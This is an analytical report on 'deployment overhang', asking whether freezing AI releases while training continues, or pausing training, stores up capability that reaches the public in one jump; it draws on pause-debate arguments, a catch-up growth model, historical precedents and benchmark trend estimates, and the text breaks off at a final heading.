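# Deployment overhang: does freezing AI releases while training continues store up a sudden jump?

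## What a release freeze stops, and what "overhang" means

During a release freeze, an artificial intelligence (AI) company stops offering new models to anyone outside the company, but it keeps training models and its staff keep using them. "Deployment overhang" refers to the worry that such a freeze stores up capability, which then reaches the public in one jump when the freeze ends. This worry comes from an older argument that computing power accumulates during pauses in training. Because people use "overhang" for both, it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other.

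Suppose a company stops all general releases for a year. On a made-up capability scale, its best public model scores 100 at the start and its best in-house model, a few months newer, scores 103. If its researchers add ten points a year, the in-house model scores 113 when the freeze ends, while customers still have the one that scores 100. The gap is then thirteen points, three of which would have been there without the freeze. Ending the freeze can change what outsiders are able to get, but it creates no new capability, because staff were already working with the 113-point model. How much outsiders gain that day depends on whether the company releases its newest model at once and whether a rival has already released something as good.

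### From training run to general release

This report is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the life of such a model into development, deployment and post-deployment. A freeze stops only part of "deployment", so a finer division is more useful here.

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains the model on a very large body of text and code to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes one such test, in which the company replays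 past user conversations with the candidate model supplying the answers, to estimate how often it will misbehave once it is public.

Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if staff use it for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. Other writers reserve the term for models that nobody outside the company can use. The difference matters when counting a backlog of unreleased models, because a model on general release adds nothing to it, even if staff use it heavily for internal work.

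These stages overlap in practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that staff were already using its Mythos Preview model widely in the later stages of its development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) records that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Some internal models are never released. Internal use may also come before testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that companies operate internal systems with fewer safeguards and less systematic evaluation than public ones, but calls this speculative because outsiders can see so little.

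After internal deployment, a developer may grant restricted access, which lets chosen outside users work with the model. General release makes the model available to any customer as an app, through a programming interface that customers' software can send requests to, or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer can later switch off an app or interface but cannot recall weights that people have copied.

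A training moratorium applies at the other end of this sequence and affects almost none of the same steps as a release freeze. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports some agreement that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above a threshold, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Smaller models and novel uses would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator.

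| Stage | Release freeze | Training moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Continues | Stops above the limit |
| Reinforcement learning | Continues | Stops where it counts towards the limit |
| Testing | Continues | Continues, on permitted models |
| Internal deployment | Continues | Continues, with permitted models |
| Restricted access | Stops, unless the freeze exempts chosen users | Continues |
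| General release | Stops | Continues |

The upper rows matter most. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, points out that to the extent that companies learn from training and not from serving customers, a halt to deployment alone leaves them free to learn how to build more powerful models.

The two policies also need different boundaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the line between "research" and "deployment" inside a company is blurred enough for working systems to escape regulation altogether. A release freeze does not depend on that line, because it permits both activities inside the company. It needs only a line between people inside the company and people outside. The phrase "deployment overhang" is therefore slightly misleading. *Staged release*, a post on releasing models in steps, counts use exclusively within the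 lab as deployment but not as release, so by its definitions a release freeze lets a good deal of deployment continue.

### The release backlog

Two quantities make the idea exact. The internal frontier, I(t), is the capability at time t of the best model that exists inside any developer. The public frontier, P(t), is the capability of the best model on general release from any developer. The release backlog is the gap between them:

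B(t) = I(t) − P(t)

The backlog cannot fall below zero, since a developer also has in-house any model it offers to the public. A model under restricted access raises I(t) but not P(t), so it counts toward the backlog even though some outsiders are using it.

Because these definitions cover "any developer", a release by one company can shrink the backlog while another company's releases are frozen. If a rival outside the freeze releases a model that scores 109, the company with thirteen points in store is still holding back thirteen points from its own customers, but the backlog for the world falls to four. Only a freeze that binds every developer holds P(t) still, so that B(t) grows by exactly as much as I(t) does. A training moratorium that still allows releases reduces the backlog, because I(t) stays roughly where it was while developers release what they had already finished.

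OpenAI worked through a small backlog of this kind in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model built in four sizes. It released the version with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November, according to an OpenAI report that *Staged release* quotes. The May release included sample text from all four sizes, so the largest model had existed for at least about six months before outsiders could run it. In the meantime, they got access to progressively larger versions.

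The subtraction assumes that one number can measure capability. A withheld model might be far ahead at finding software flaws and barely ahead at anything else, and B(t) on a general scale would then understate the lead people worry about. Companies may also release models derived from the one they withhold. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected developers to train a large model, withhold it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning smaller models trained to reproduce much of what the large one does. Customers would then see regular new products while the gap between the released and withheld models remained.

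A backlog does not need a freeze to exist, either. In the same interview study, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small and the answers are guesses about future conduct, but they are a reason to measure how much a freeze adds to the backlog instead of assuming there would be none without it.

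### Four things people call an overhang

The oldest meaning of "overhang" is unused computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the term "hardware overhang" in *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his debate with Robin Hanson in late 2008 (LessWrong Wiki, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Processors at the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to turn that speed into thought. Whoever found the method would already have the hardware to run it, and Yudkowsky expected the result to be a "huge, discontinuous jolt".

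Two years later Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman turned this into a conditional argument. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) argues that how abruptly AI takes off depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford, with little left over for extra copies, and growth from there can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the bottleneck, computers will already be much more powerful than necessary when someone solves the problem, so the builders can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. On this reasoning, the takeoff will be more abrupt if AI arrives late.

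Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took up the idea in 2012, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, called it "computing overhang": computing power so cheap and plentiful that copies of the first human-level AI could soon outnumber people. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, made the idea part of a more general formula. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, the formula says that growth in intelligence equals optimization power (roughly, the effort going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (how hard further improvement is). Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, and so does a "content overhang", a stock of existing material that a new system can absorb. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 6* objected that both stocks had probably been used up already and could in any case be used only once.

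In all these texts, the surplus hardware is for running a finished AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) likewise defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time the software does. The debate about pausing AI shifted attention from running models to training them. Writing on that debate, AI Impacts says an overhang exists to the extent that leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training. One could measure this overhang in factors of ten in computing power. *Taboo "compute overhang"* had already reported that friends gave different answers when asked what the phrase meant, and had advised people to define it every time or stop using it.

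A training moratorium stores up computing power, which chip owners and data-centre operators accumulate while developers are not allowed to train with it. This computing power affects capability only after someone uses it in a successful training run.

A second store consists of algorithms that researchers know about but have not yet applied at full scale. Published methods are available to anyone who has read the paper, and unpublished ones only to one company's staff. Like spare chips, these methods do nothing until somebody builds a system with them. The LessWrong entry *Computing Overhang* describes a different case, in which a new algorithm suddenly gets far more out of existing machines. That algorithm was not part of the store, because nobody had found it yet. A moratorium could let known methods accumulate, since research on small models would continue. How useful they would be afterwards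 is uncertain. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements appear only with scale, or become the best choice only in larger models, so researchers limited to small ones might never find or recognise them.

"Capability overhang" usually means something different, the abilities of released models that users have not yet discovered or put to work. These abilities are already available to anyone with access to the models, so no company has to release anything and no government has to lift a ban. Instead, users have to find the right instructions or connect the model to the right tools, or firms have to reorganise jobs around it, and each of these can take a long time. The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deployment Overhang* uses the term "deployment overhang" for this gap between what systems can do and what people and institutions have learned to do with them. The encyclopedia is a minor reference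 site, but its reading is a natural one, so a reader who meets the term elsewhere should check which gap the writer means.

The release backlog is the set of finished models that a developer is holding back. Releasing them takes a decision and enough chips to serve customers. Training is over, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and needs about eight to run. Someone replied that a single training run can therefore take the world from nobody having some level of ability to anyone with the weights being able to run many copies. Of the things people call an overhang, the release backlog can reach the public fastest. It is also the only one that may have effects before it is released, because staff can use an unreleased model throughout the freeze, whereas an idle chip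 has no effect.

### Three cases

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published an account of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model so far, but declined to release the model generally because of its hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that a selected group of technology partners got access. If no public model matched Mythos Preview, the internal frontier was above the public one that day, and the difference was a release backlog. The partners' access did not change this, but it meant the capability was having effects outside the company.

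Suppose a developer has released its best model to everyone, and most customers use it to tidy up their emails. They may still have a great deal to gain from it, but the backlog is zero because I(t) and P(t) are the same model. Lifting a freeze would give these customers nothing new, and a freeze would not stop them from learning to use the model they have. A forecast of the jump at the end of a freeze would be too high if it included these unused gains, because they were available all along.

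The idle data centre comes from a thought experiment in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, in which a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware keeps improving, and then ends completely. If developers had released everything they had before the ban, there would be no backlog during it, however many new chips stood unused. When the ban ended, the best model would still be the old one, inside the companies as well as outside. Developers could then train a better one with far more computing power than before, but they would have nothing new to release until they had done so.

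## The overhang argument against pausing training

Several people in the 2023 debate about pausing AI opposed a pause even though they thought AI was dangerous. One reason was the compute overhang, the computing power that developers would accumulate during a pause. These opponents expected developers to use all of it at once when the pause ended.

In Astral Codex Ten's version of the argument, companies stop training large models for six months. Chips keep improving during the pause, and research on training methods slows only slightly. When the pause ends, every company rushes to build a model that uses the better hardware, so AI makes in one jump the progress it would otherwise have made in small steps. On this view, small steps are safer because developers can find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones.

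*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a reply to such worries by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes a prediction by Nora Belrose, who took part in the debate. She expects the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, and developers could train on the better hardware as soon as the ban ended. Matthew Barnett was more concerned about pauses with no end date. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought such a pause would either collapse, disastrously releasing the stored computing power, or need ever harsher international pressure to stay in force.

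Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. The inputs to AI progress, above all computing power, keep growing during the pause.
2. The pause ends, and it ends abruptly.
3. Developers can quickly turn the stored inputs into more capable models.
4. Progress after the pause is therefore abnormally fast.
5. Fast progress is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer time.

Even if all five are true, whether a pause does more harm than good also depends on what people get done while it lasts. The argument fails if any of the five is false, and critics have attacked each of them.

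Most people in the debate thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, which made a six-month pause look useless. If they were right, the pause would also be fairly harmless, because a pause that delays no training run creates no overhang.

### How much computing power a pause stores

Estimates of what would accumulate during a pause differ enormously. On the trend Belrose used, three years of better chips would let the same budget buy about 2.3 times as much computing. If a new generation of chips instead arrived every year, each four times as fast as the last, the factor would be 64. If algorithms also improved 64-fold and budgets doubled every year, the first training runs after a three-year pause would have more than 30,000 times the effective computing power of the last runs before it.

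These sums depend on the inputs growing just as fast with a pause as without one. Critics reply that companies order chips, build data centres and hire researchers largely because they expect to train bigger models. A government ban on bigger models would give chipmakers less reason to invest in new designs and factories, investors less reason to fund AI companies, and students less reason to enter the field. Some critics saw support for this in the chip shortage of 2023. Manufacturers had failed to keep up with demand during a boom, so they seemed unlikely to expand quickly during a ban.

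Defenders of the argument reply that the shortage may have come from physical limits on how fast anyone can build a chip factory, or from a dominant supplier with little reason to produce more. They also point out that during a pause, people would still want graphics cards for games, and AI companies would still need hardware to serve customers with existing models. Chipmakers also commit to research and factories years ahead, so a drop in demand would take some time to affect what they produce.

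Both sides have a point, and which effect is larger depends on how long people expect the pause to last. If they expect six months, hardly anyone will cancel hardware orders, but little overhang can build up in that time. A ten-year pause gives hardware far more time to improve, but it also gives the industry far more reason to spend its money elsewhere. The overhang therefore probably grows with the length of the pause, but more slowly than the pre-pause trend would suggest. Belrose's figures for ten and twenty years depend heavily on growth that such a long pause would weaken.

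Another answer from PauseAI is to pause the relevant hardware improvements as well, which would directly reduce the computing power that builds up during a training pause. But this would be harder to get through a legislature, since the same chips go into home computers and scientific equipment, and it wouldn't remove the chips that companies already own.

### Whether the pause ends, and how

Stored computing power does not cause a jump if nobody is ever allowed to train with it, and PauseAI relies on this point. It proposes an indefinite pause that would end only once there is broad technical and democratic agreement that people know how to build frontier models safely. In the meantime, regulators could approve particular training runs. Under this plan, developers could use the stored hardware only after the main danger had passed.

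It is unclear whether anyone could keep to the plan. PauseAI itself expects governments to settle on a political compromise instead of its proposal. Astral Codex Ten adds that enforcement would get harder because, as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model could be trained on a smaller computer. Regulators would have to restrict smaller and smaller machines, and eventually laptops. It guesses that a total stop might last a few decades before governments gave up. A pause that ends because nobody can enforce it is close to the worst case for the overhang argument, since no authority could then control how fast developers used what had built up.

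AI Impacts lists less dramatic ways for a cap on training to end suddenly. The law could expire on a set date, or the condition for lifting it could be met. A court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it because opinion had changed or a rival country had pulled ahead. AI Impacts advises anyone designing a cap to think about what comes after it, and prefers safety audits of training runs, or a cap that rises gradually, to one that ends all at once. With a rising cap, developers would get to use the stored computing power a little at a time. Belrose doubted that this would be politically possible, arguing that pressure to lift a pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up.

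Past moratoria give the overhang argument little support. Barnett pointed to temporary bans that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Other bans were only partly lifted. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), and a year later a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines that still prohibited some experiments. Researchers did not go from a complete ban to complete freedom overnight in either case. But AI promises more money and military power than any of these technologies did, so the pressure to lift a ban on it could well be stronger.

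### Turning stored inputs into better models

AI Impacts describes two simple pictures of what happens if the pause ends abruptly and developers have a great deal of unused computing power. In one, there is an underlying curve of possible progress, and developers jump back up to it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere in between but does not know where.

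It suggests asking how much worse than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computing power. If it would have been nearly as good, most of the progress between 2018 and GPT-4 came from computing power, and a large jump after a pause is plausible. If it would have been much worse, those years also produced progress that extra chips can't replace.

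Practice probably matters too. A team will do better at a training run of 10^28 arithmetic operations if it completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, although AI Impacts doesn't know how much better. AI progress also feeds on itself in several ways. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the next ones. They also attract researchers, their users generate data, and they may speed up the research itself. A pause weakens all of these effects, so AI Impacts concludes that a full catch-up is even less realistic than it would otherwise seem.

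This objection doesn't rule out a partial jump. Developers who resume training with ten times the computing power may still progress faster than before the pause, even if their teams are out of practice.

### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts doubted that good historical analogues existed. The researcher there who proposed the thought experiment of a five-year worldwide ban later looked for some in two collections of data, which together contained several hundred graphs. One held 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced in sudden leaps. The other was the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track how a technology's cost and output changed over time.

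The researcher looked for graphs that showed a clear upward trend, then a pause, then unusually rapid growth back to the old trend. Such a graph counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the growth afterwards. The researcher also considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the gap. The record rose very fast for two years, but it never quite got back to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and another pause followed. Few people spent much money on the contest. If fast cars had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in one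 sooner and avoided the jump.

Other candidates failed the test. Optical cable capacity stopped growing for a time and then jumped back to trend, but the technology itself caused the delay, because the next generation needed three design changes to work together. Particle accelerators had similar pauses when existing designs reached their limits. Prohibition in the United States was an actual ban that was later lifted, lasting from 1920 to 1933, and industry in general became more efficient during that time. However, the researcher could not find comparable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

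A reader proposed warships as an example of overhang, because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship building and the United States then built ships, especially aircraft carriers, at an extraordinary rate in the Second World War. The researcher found the tonnage figures too unreliable to use. The war is also enough to explain the building, since a country under attack spends far more on its navy whether or not a treaty previously limited it.

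The researcher concluded that an overhang after a pause in AI is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. This seems right, though the several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Most technologies are never interrupted from outside for long while their main input keeps improving, and graphs without such an interruption can't show whether an overhang would have followed one. Many of the series also had no clear trend to return to. The researcher could have missed partial catch-ups too, having searched for a return to the old trend line.

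The land speed case suggests that we should expect an overhang when the paused field buys little of the technology it depends on. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the halt in racing did not slow engine development. AI companies are among the largest buyers of the chips they use, so a pause in AI would slow the development of chips, its main input.

### A model of catch-up growth

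Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out exactly how far a developer would catch up under simple assumptions. Gan, an economist, models a single AI lab whose capability F rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here K is the lab's total computing power and x is the share it spends on making models more capable. The exponent ε measures how much extra computing power speeds up research. In Gan's main scenario it is one half, so a lab needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast. The term φ(F) represents the help researchers get from the lab's own models, which grows as the models improve. Research capacity is the part in brackets raised to the power ε. Since computing power grows at a steady rate G, research capacity grows at the rate γ = εG.

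In this model, getting from one level of capability to the next takes a fixed amount of research work, whenever the lab does it. A pause costs the lab the work it would have done in that time, and it reaches every later milestone only after making up the loss. If the lab pauses at time z for a period δ, a milestone due at time t0 arrives instead at time tp, where

exp(γ·tp) = exp(γ·t0) + exp(γ·z) · (exp(γ·δ) − 1)

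The last term is the missed work, which stays the same size for every later milestone while the lab's capacity to make it up keeps growing.

Suppose research capacity doubles every year. With ε at one half, this requires computing power to double every six months, which is about how fast training compute has grown since the early 2010s, according to an estimate that Gan cites. Each exponential then becomes a power of two. If the lab pauses for one year at the start of year 2, the missed work is 2^3 − 2^2 = 4 units. For a milestone due at year 3, the right-hand side is 8 + 4 = 12, or 2^3.58, so the milestone comes about seven months late. For one due at year 5, it is 32 + 4 = 36, or 2^5.17, so the delay is about two months.

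The catch-up is slower if research capacity doubles only every two years, as it would if computing power doubled yearly:

| Milestone due without a pause | Delay if capacity doubles every year | Delay if capacity doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Just after year 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Year 3 | 7.0 months | 8.9 months |
| Year 4 | 3.9 months | 6.5 months |
| Year 5 | 2.0 months | 4.7 months |
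| Year 6 | 1.0 month | 3.4 months |

In the faster case, the lab resumes work with twice the research capacity it had when it stopped, so its models improve twice as fast as before the pause. After a three-year pause, they would improve eight times as fast as before. These figures illustrate the fourth premise of the overhang argument.

However, the lab never overtakes the path it would have followed, because the missed work is always greater than zero. It also doesn't work faster than a lab that never paused. Between years 3 and 4 both labs do eight units of research, so the one that paused stays four units behind. The delay shrinks only because four units take less and less time to do. If computing power stopped growing, the delay would stay at twelve months, which is the second of AI Impacts' two pictures. The faster research capacity grows, the closer the result comes to the first picture,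 in which developers return to the old curve at once.

These results depend on assumptions that mostly favour the overhang argument. The model assumes that chip orders do not fall and computing power grows as fast during the pause as before it. It also assumes that the lab can use all of its new hardware from the first day, and that its researchers have neither left nor lost their skills. Real developers would probably catch up more slowly. However, the model also assumes that the lab finds no better training methods during the pause, that its safety research has no effect, and that no competitor pushes it to spend more on research afterwards than it did before.

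A lab doesn't have to use its extra hardware to go faster. In Gan's scenario, where computing power quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original path with one eighth of its computing power, instead of the half it would have needed a year earlier. It can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. A government that could enforce a limit on research computing could therefore end a pause without any burst of progress, but it would have to keep some restrictions in place.

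### What stored algorithms would add

Most proposed moratoria would let researchers keep testing ideas on small models. When the pause ended, developers would have new methods as well as more chips. Gan's model leaves out the new methods, but they are easy to add.

Suppose that methods discovered during the one-year pause make all research twice as productive from year 3 onwards, and that a lab which never paused would have found them too. Both labs then work twice as fast, so the paused lab doesn't get ahead. It is still behind by the same four units of work, but it makes them up in half the time. It reaches a milestone that the other lab reaches at year 3 about four months late instead of seven, and one that the other lab reaches at year 5 about one month late instead of two.

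To get ahead, the lab would need to discover more during the pause than it would have without one. If only the paused lab found the new methods, it would pass its old path about seven months after resuming. This would require companies that couldn't run large training jobs to move their staff and money to algorithms and get good results. AI Impacts finds this implausible. It doubts that researchers can switch so easily between the two kinds of work, or that a lack of money was holding the companies back. It is also hard to see why a company that could have made much faster progress on algorithms hadn't already done so.

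Some proposals would try to stop algorithmic progress as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. PauseAI also supports a pause on relevant algorithmic improvements, but concedes that this would be harder to enforce because software is harder to trace than hardware. Secret or informal work could still add to the overhang if enforcement is patchy.

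A ban on research may also backfire by speeding up later progress. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as three separate overhangs, which differ in size and in how fast developers can use them up. It concludes that if powerful AI is close, pausing software improvements can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff, partly because developers could run more AI researchers when it began. These AI researchers might then quickly find the improvements that human researchers had been barred from looking for. Scher and colleagues' ban would reduce the stock of known methods but leave more for AI to discover later. Whether this matters depends on how soon AI can do such research.

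### Whether catching up is worse than never stopping

The fifth premise is about how time is divided between weaker and stronger models. In the worked example, the lab spends an extra twelve months at its year-2 level, then makes the next three years of progress in 26 months instead of 36. People get a year more with the weaker models and ten months less with the stronger ones, and the lab reaches the year-5 milestone two months late.

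Those ten months could be more useful to safety researchers than the twelve. AI Impacts argues that researchers benefit most from time when very dangerous models are near, because they have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Belrose took a similar view of the years before large language models. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought that period's theoretical work was wrong and had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that some of it was right and had anticipated the direction of later research.

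The time researchers lose depends on how fast developers can use up the overhang. If the most dangerous stretch of progress would take two years without a pause but 18 months after one, researchers lose six months with the most informative models. They would lose nearly all of the two years only if developers could get through the whole stretch in a few weeks or months. In Gan's model, progress after a short pause is much slower than that.

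Gan also estimates how a pause affects the risk of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. His estimate includes two sources of risk. One builds up with every month that an AI model of a given capability is in use. The other comes from each step to a stronger model, and depends on the size of the step but not on how quickly the lab takes it. A pause adds months with the current model, but catching up afterwards reduces the time spent with each later, more dangerous model.

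Gan's scenario covers the 18 months from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. With no pause, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 percent, a figure he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A one-year pause at the start, during which nobody learns anything about safety, lowers the chance by almost five percentage points. The early model is not very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk, and the lab then moves faster through the dangerous capability levels. Starting the pause after about month 13 raises the risk.

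The model assumes that taking a step faster does not make it more dangerous, so its result does not refute the fifth premise. Gan acknowledges that catching up can add to the danger if hurried steps are riskier than slow ones, as the overhang argument holds. The starting figure is also a judgment rather than a measurement. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

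The results are very different when the pause does teach something. If the lab in the same scenario pauses for a year at the start, moves its research computing to safety work, and then resumes at its original pace without catching up, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. Gan also tests a version of Belrose's point, in which safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half of what researchers learn early loses its value by the end. The best time to pause is then about halfway through the 18 months, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. In this scenario, the need for advanced models is a reason to pause a little later, but a weak reason not to pause at all. The test does not cover what happens if the lab rushes after the pause.

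People still worried about overhangs in 2026. Gan reports that Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Gan also reports that the AI Futures Project warned that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. The group nevertheless wants a pause, and treats the overhang as a reason to be careful about how the pause ends. Semafor describes the group's plan for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary halt to frontier research, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules to control when AI above a given level of capability is developed.

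## How a backlog of unreleased capability builds

During a release freeze, developers keep training better models, so their best internal models improve while the best public ones stay the same. A pause in training instead leaves them with spare chips that they still have to use to train better models.

If every developer obeys the freeze, the backlog after time T is

B(T) = B(0) + r·g·T

Here B(0) is the gap on the first day of the freeze, g is the normal yearly gain in capability, and r is the speed of progress inside the companies relative to normal. If the freeze has no effect on research, r is 1. Only the last term, r·g·T, comes from the freeze.

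### The backlog in index points

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The website Globaia explains that only differences between scores are meaningful on such a scale. The index therefore suits measuring a backlog, which is the gap in capability between released and unreleased models.

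Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without this ability, the rate was 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch put the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, and its *Machine Learning Trends* gives 15.5 since the start of 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 13 to 18.

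The table shows how much a freeze would add to the backlog at a rate of 14 to 15 points a year. Its last two columns use a second measure, the time horizon, explained below.

| Length of freeze | ECI points added, r = 1 | ECI points added, r = 0.7 | Time horizon multiplied by, r = 1 | Time horizon multiplied by, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Six months | 7 to 7.5 | 4.9 to 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
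| One year | 14 to 15 | 9.8 to 10.5 | 8 | 4.3 |

The scores of released models allow a rough estimate of how fast a backlog would build. GPT-5 set a record of 150 on August 7, 2025, and a year later the record was 162.5, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If every developer had stopped releasing models after GPT-5 but kept training at the same pace, a backlog of about 12.5 points would have built up in that year.

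The largest single step in Epoch's list of record-setting models came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier. Most steps are much smaller. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, a new record came every seven or eight weeks and added about 2 points on average. At that pace, a freeze of about five months would store up a 6-point jump. A six-week freeze might hold up one record-setting model or none, and its effect would be hard to distinguish from measurement error, since Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

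Forecasts for longer freezes are uncertain too. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, but the 90 percent prediction interval for a record-setting model at that date is 166 to 176. If all developers had frozen releases after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, they would have stored 7.5 points by the new year according to the trend, with a range of 4 to 14 points based on the interval.

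### The backlog in time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures it by giving models tasks that people have also attempted. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the time horizon of frontier models doubling every four months.

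Because this growth is exponential, the backlog is the ratio of the internal time horizon to the public one, rather than the difference between them. Over a freeze of T months, the internal time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(rT/4) while the public one stays the same. If staff and customers both start with a model that can do eight-hour tasks, after a year at normal speed (r = 1) staff have one that can do 64-hour tasks.

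The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. If a four-month doubling time were off by up to 10 percent, the ratio after a year would be between about 6.6 and 10, instead of 8.

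Equal ratios do not always mean equal progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Frontier models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this matters less for a freeze today than it would have for one in 2024.

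### What the backlog would consist of

Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed progress speeding up when reasoning models arrived, and all three concentrate on mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch had little early data for it. Epoch also warned that several curves fit the data about equally well, so nobody can state a precise growth rate.

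In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that they added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

A similar weakness appears in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous trends greatly overstate progress in practice. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly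 between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

A year's backlog would therefore probably contain a large improvement in programming and mathematics and a smaller one in work that is harder to check. The 14-point figure overstates what customers would miss if they mainly want help with that harder-to-check work. The index may be a better guide to gains in hacking, because hacking depends on programming.

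### Whether public models understate the growth rate

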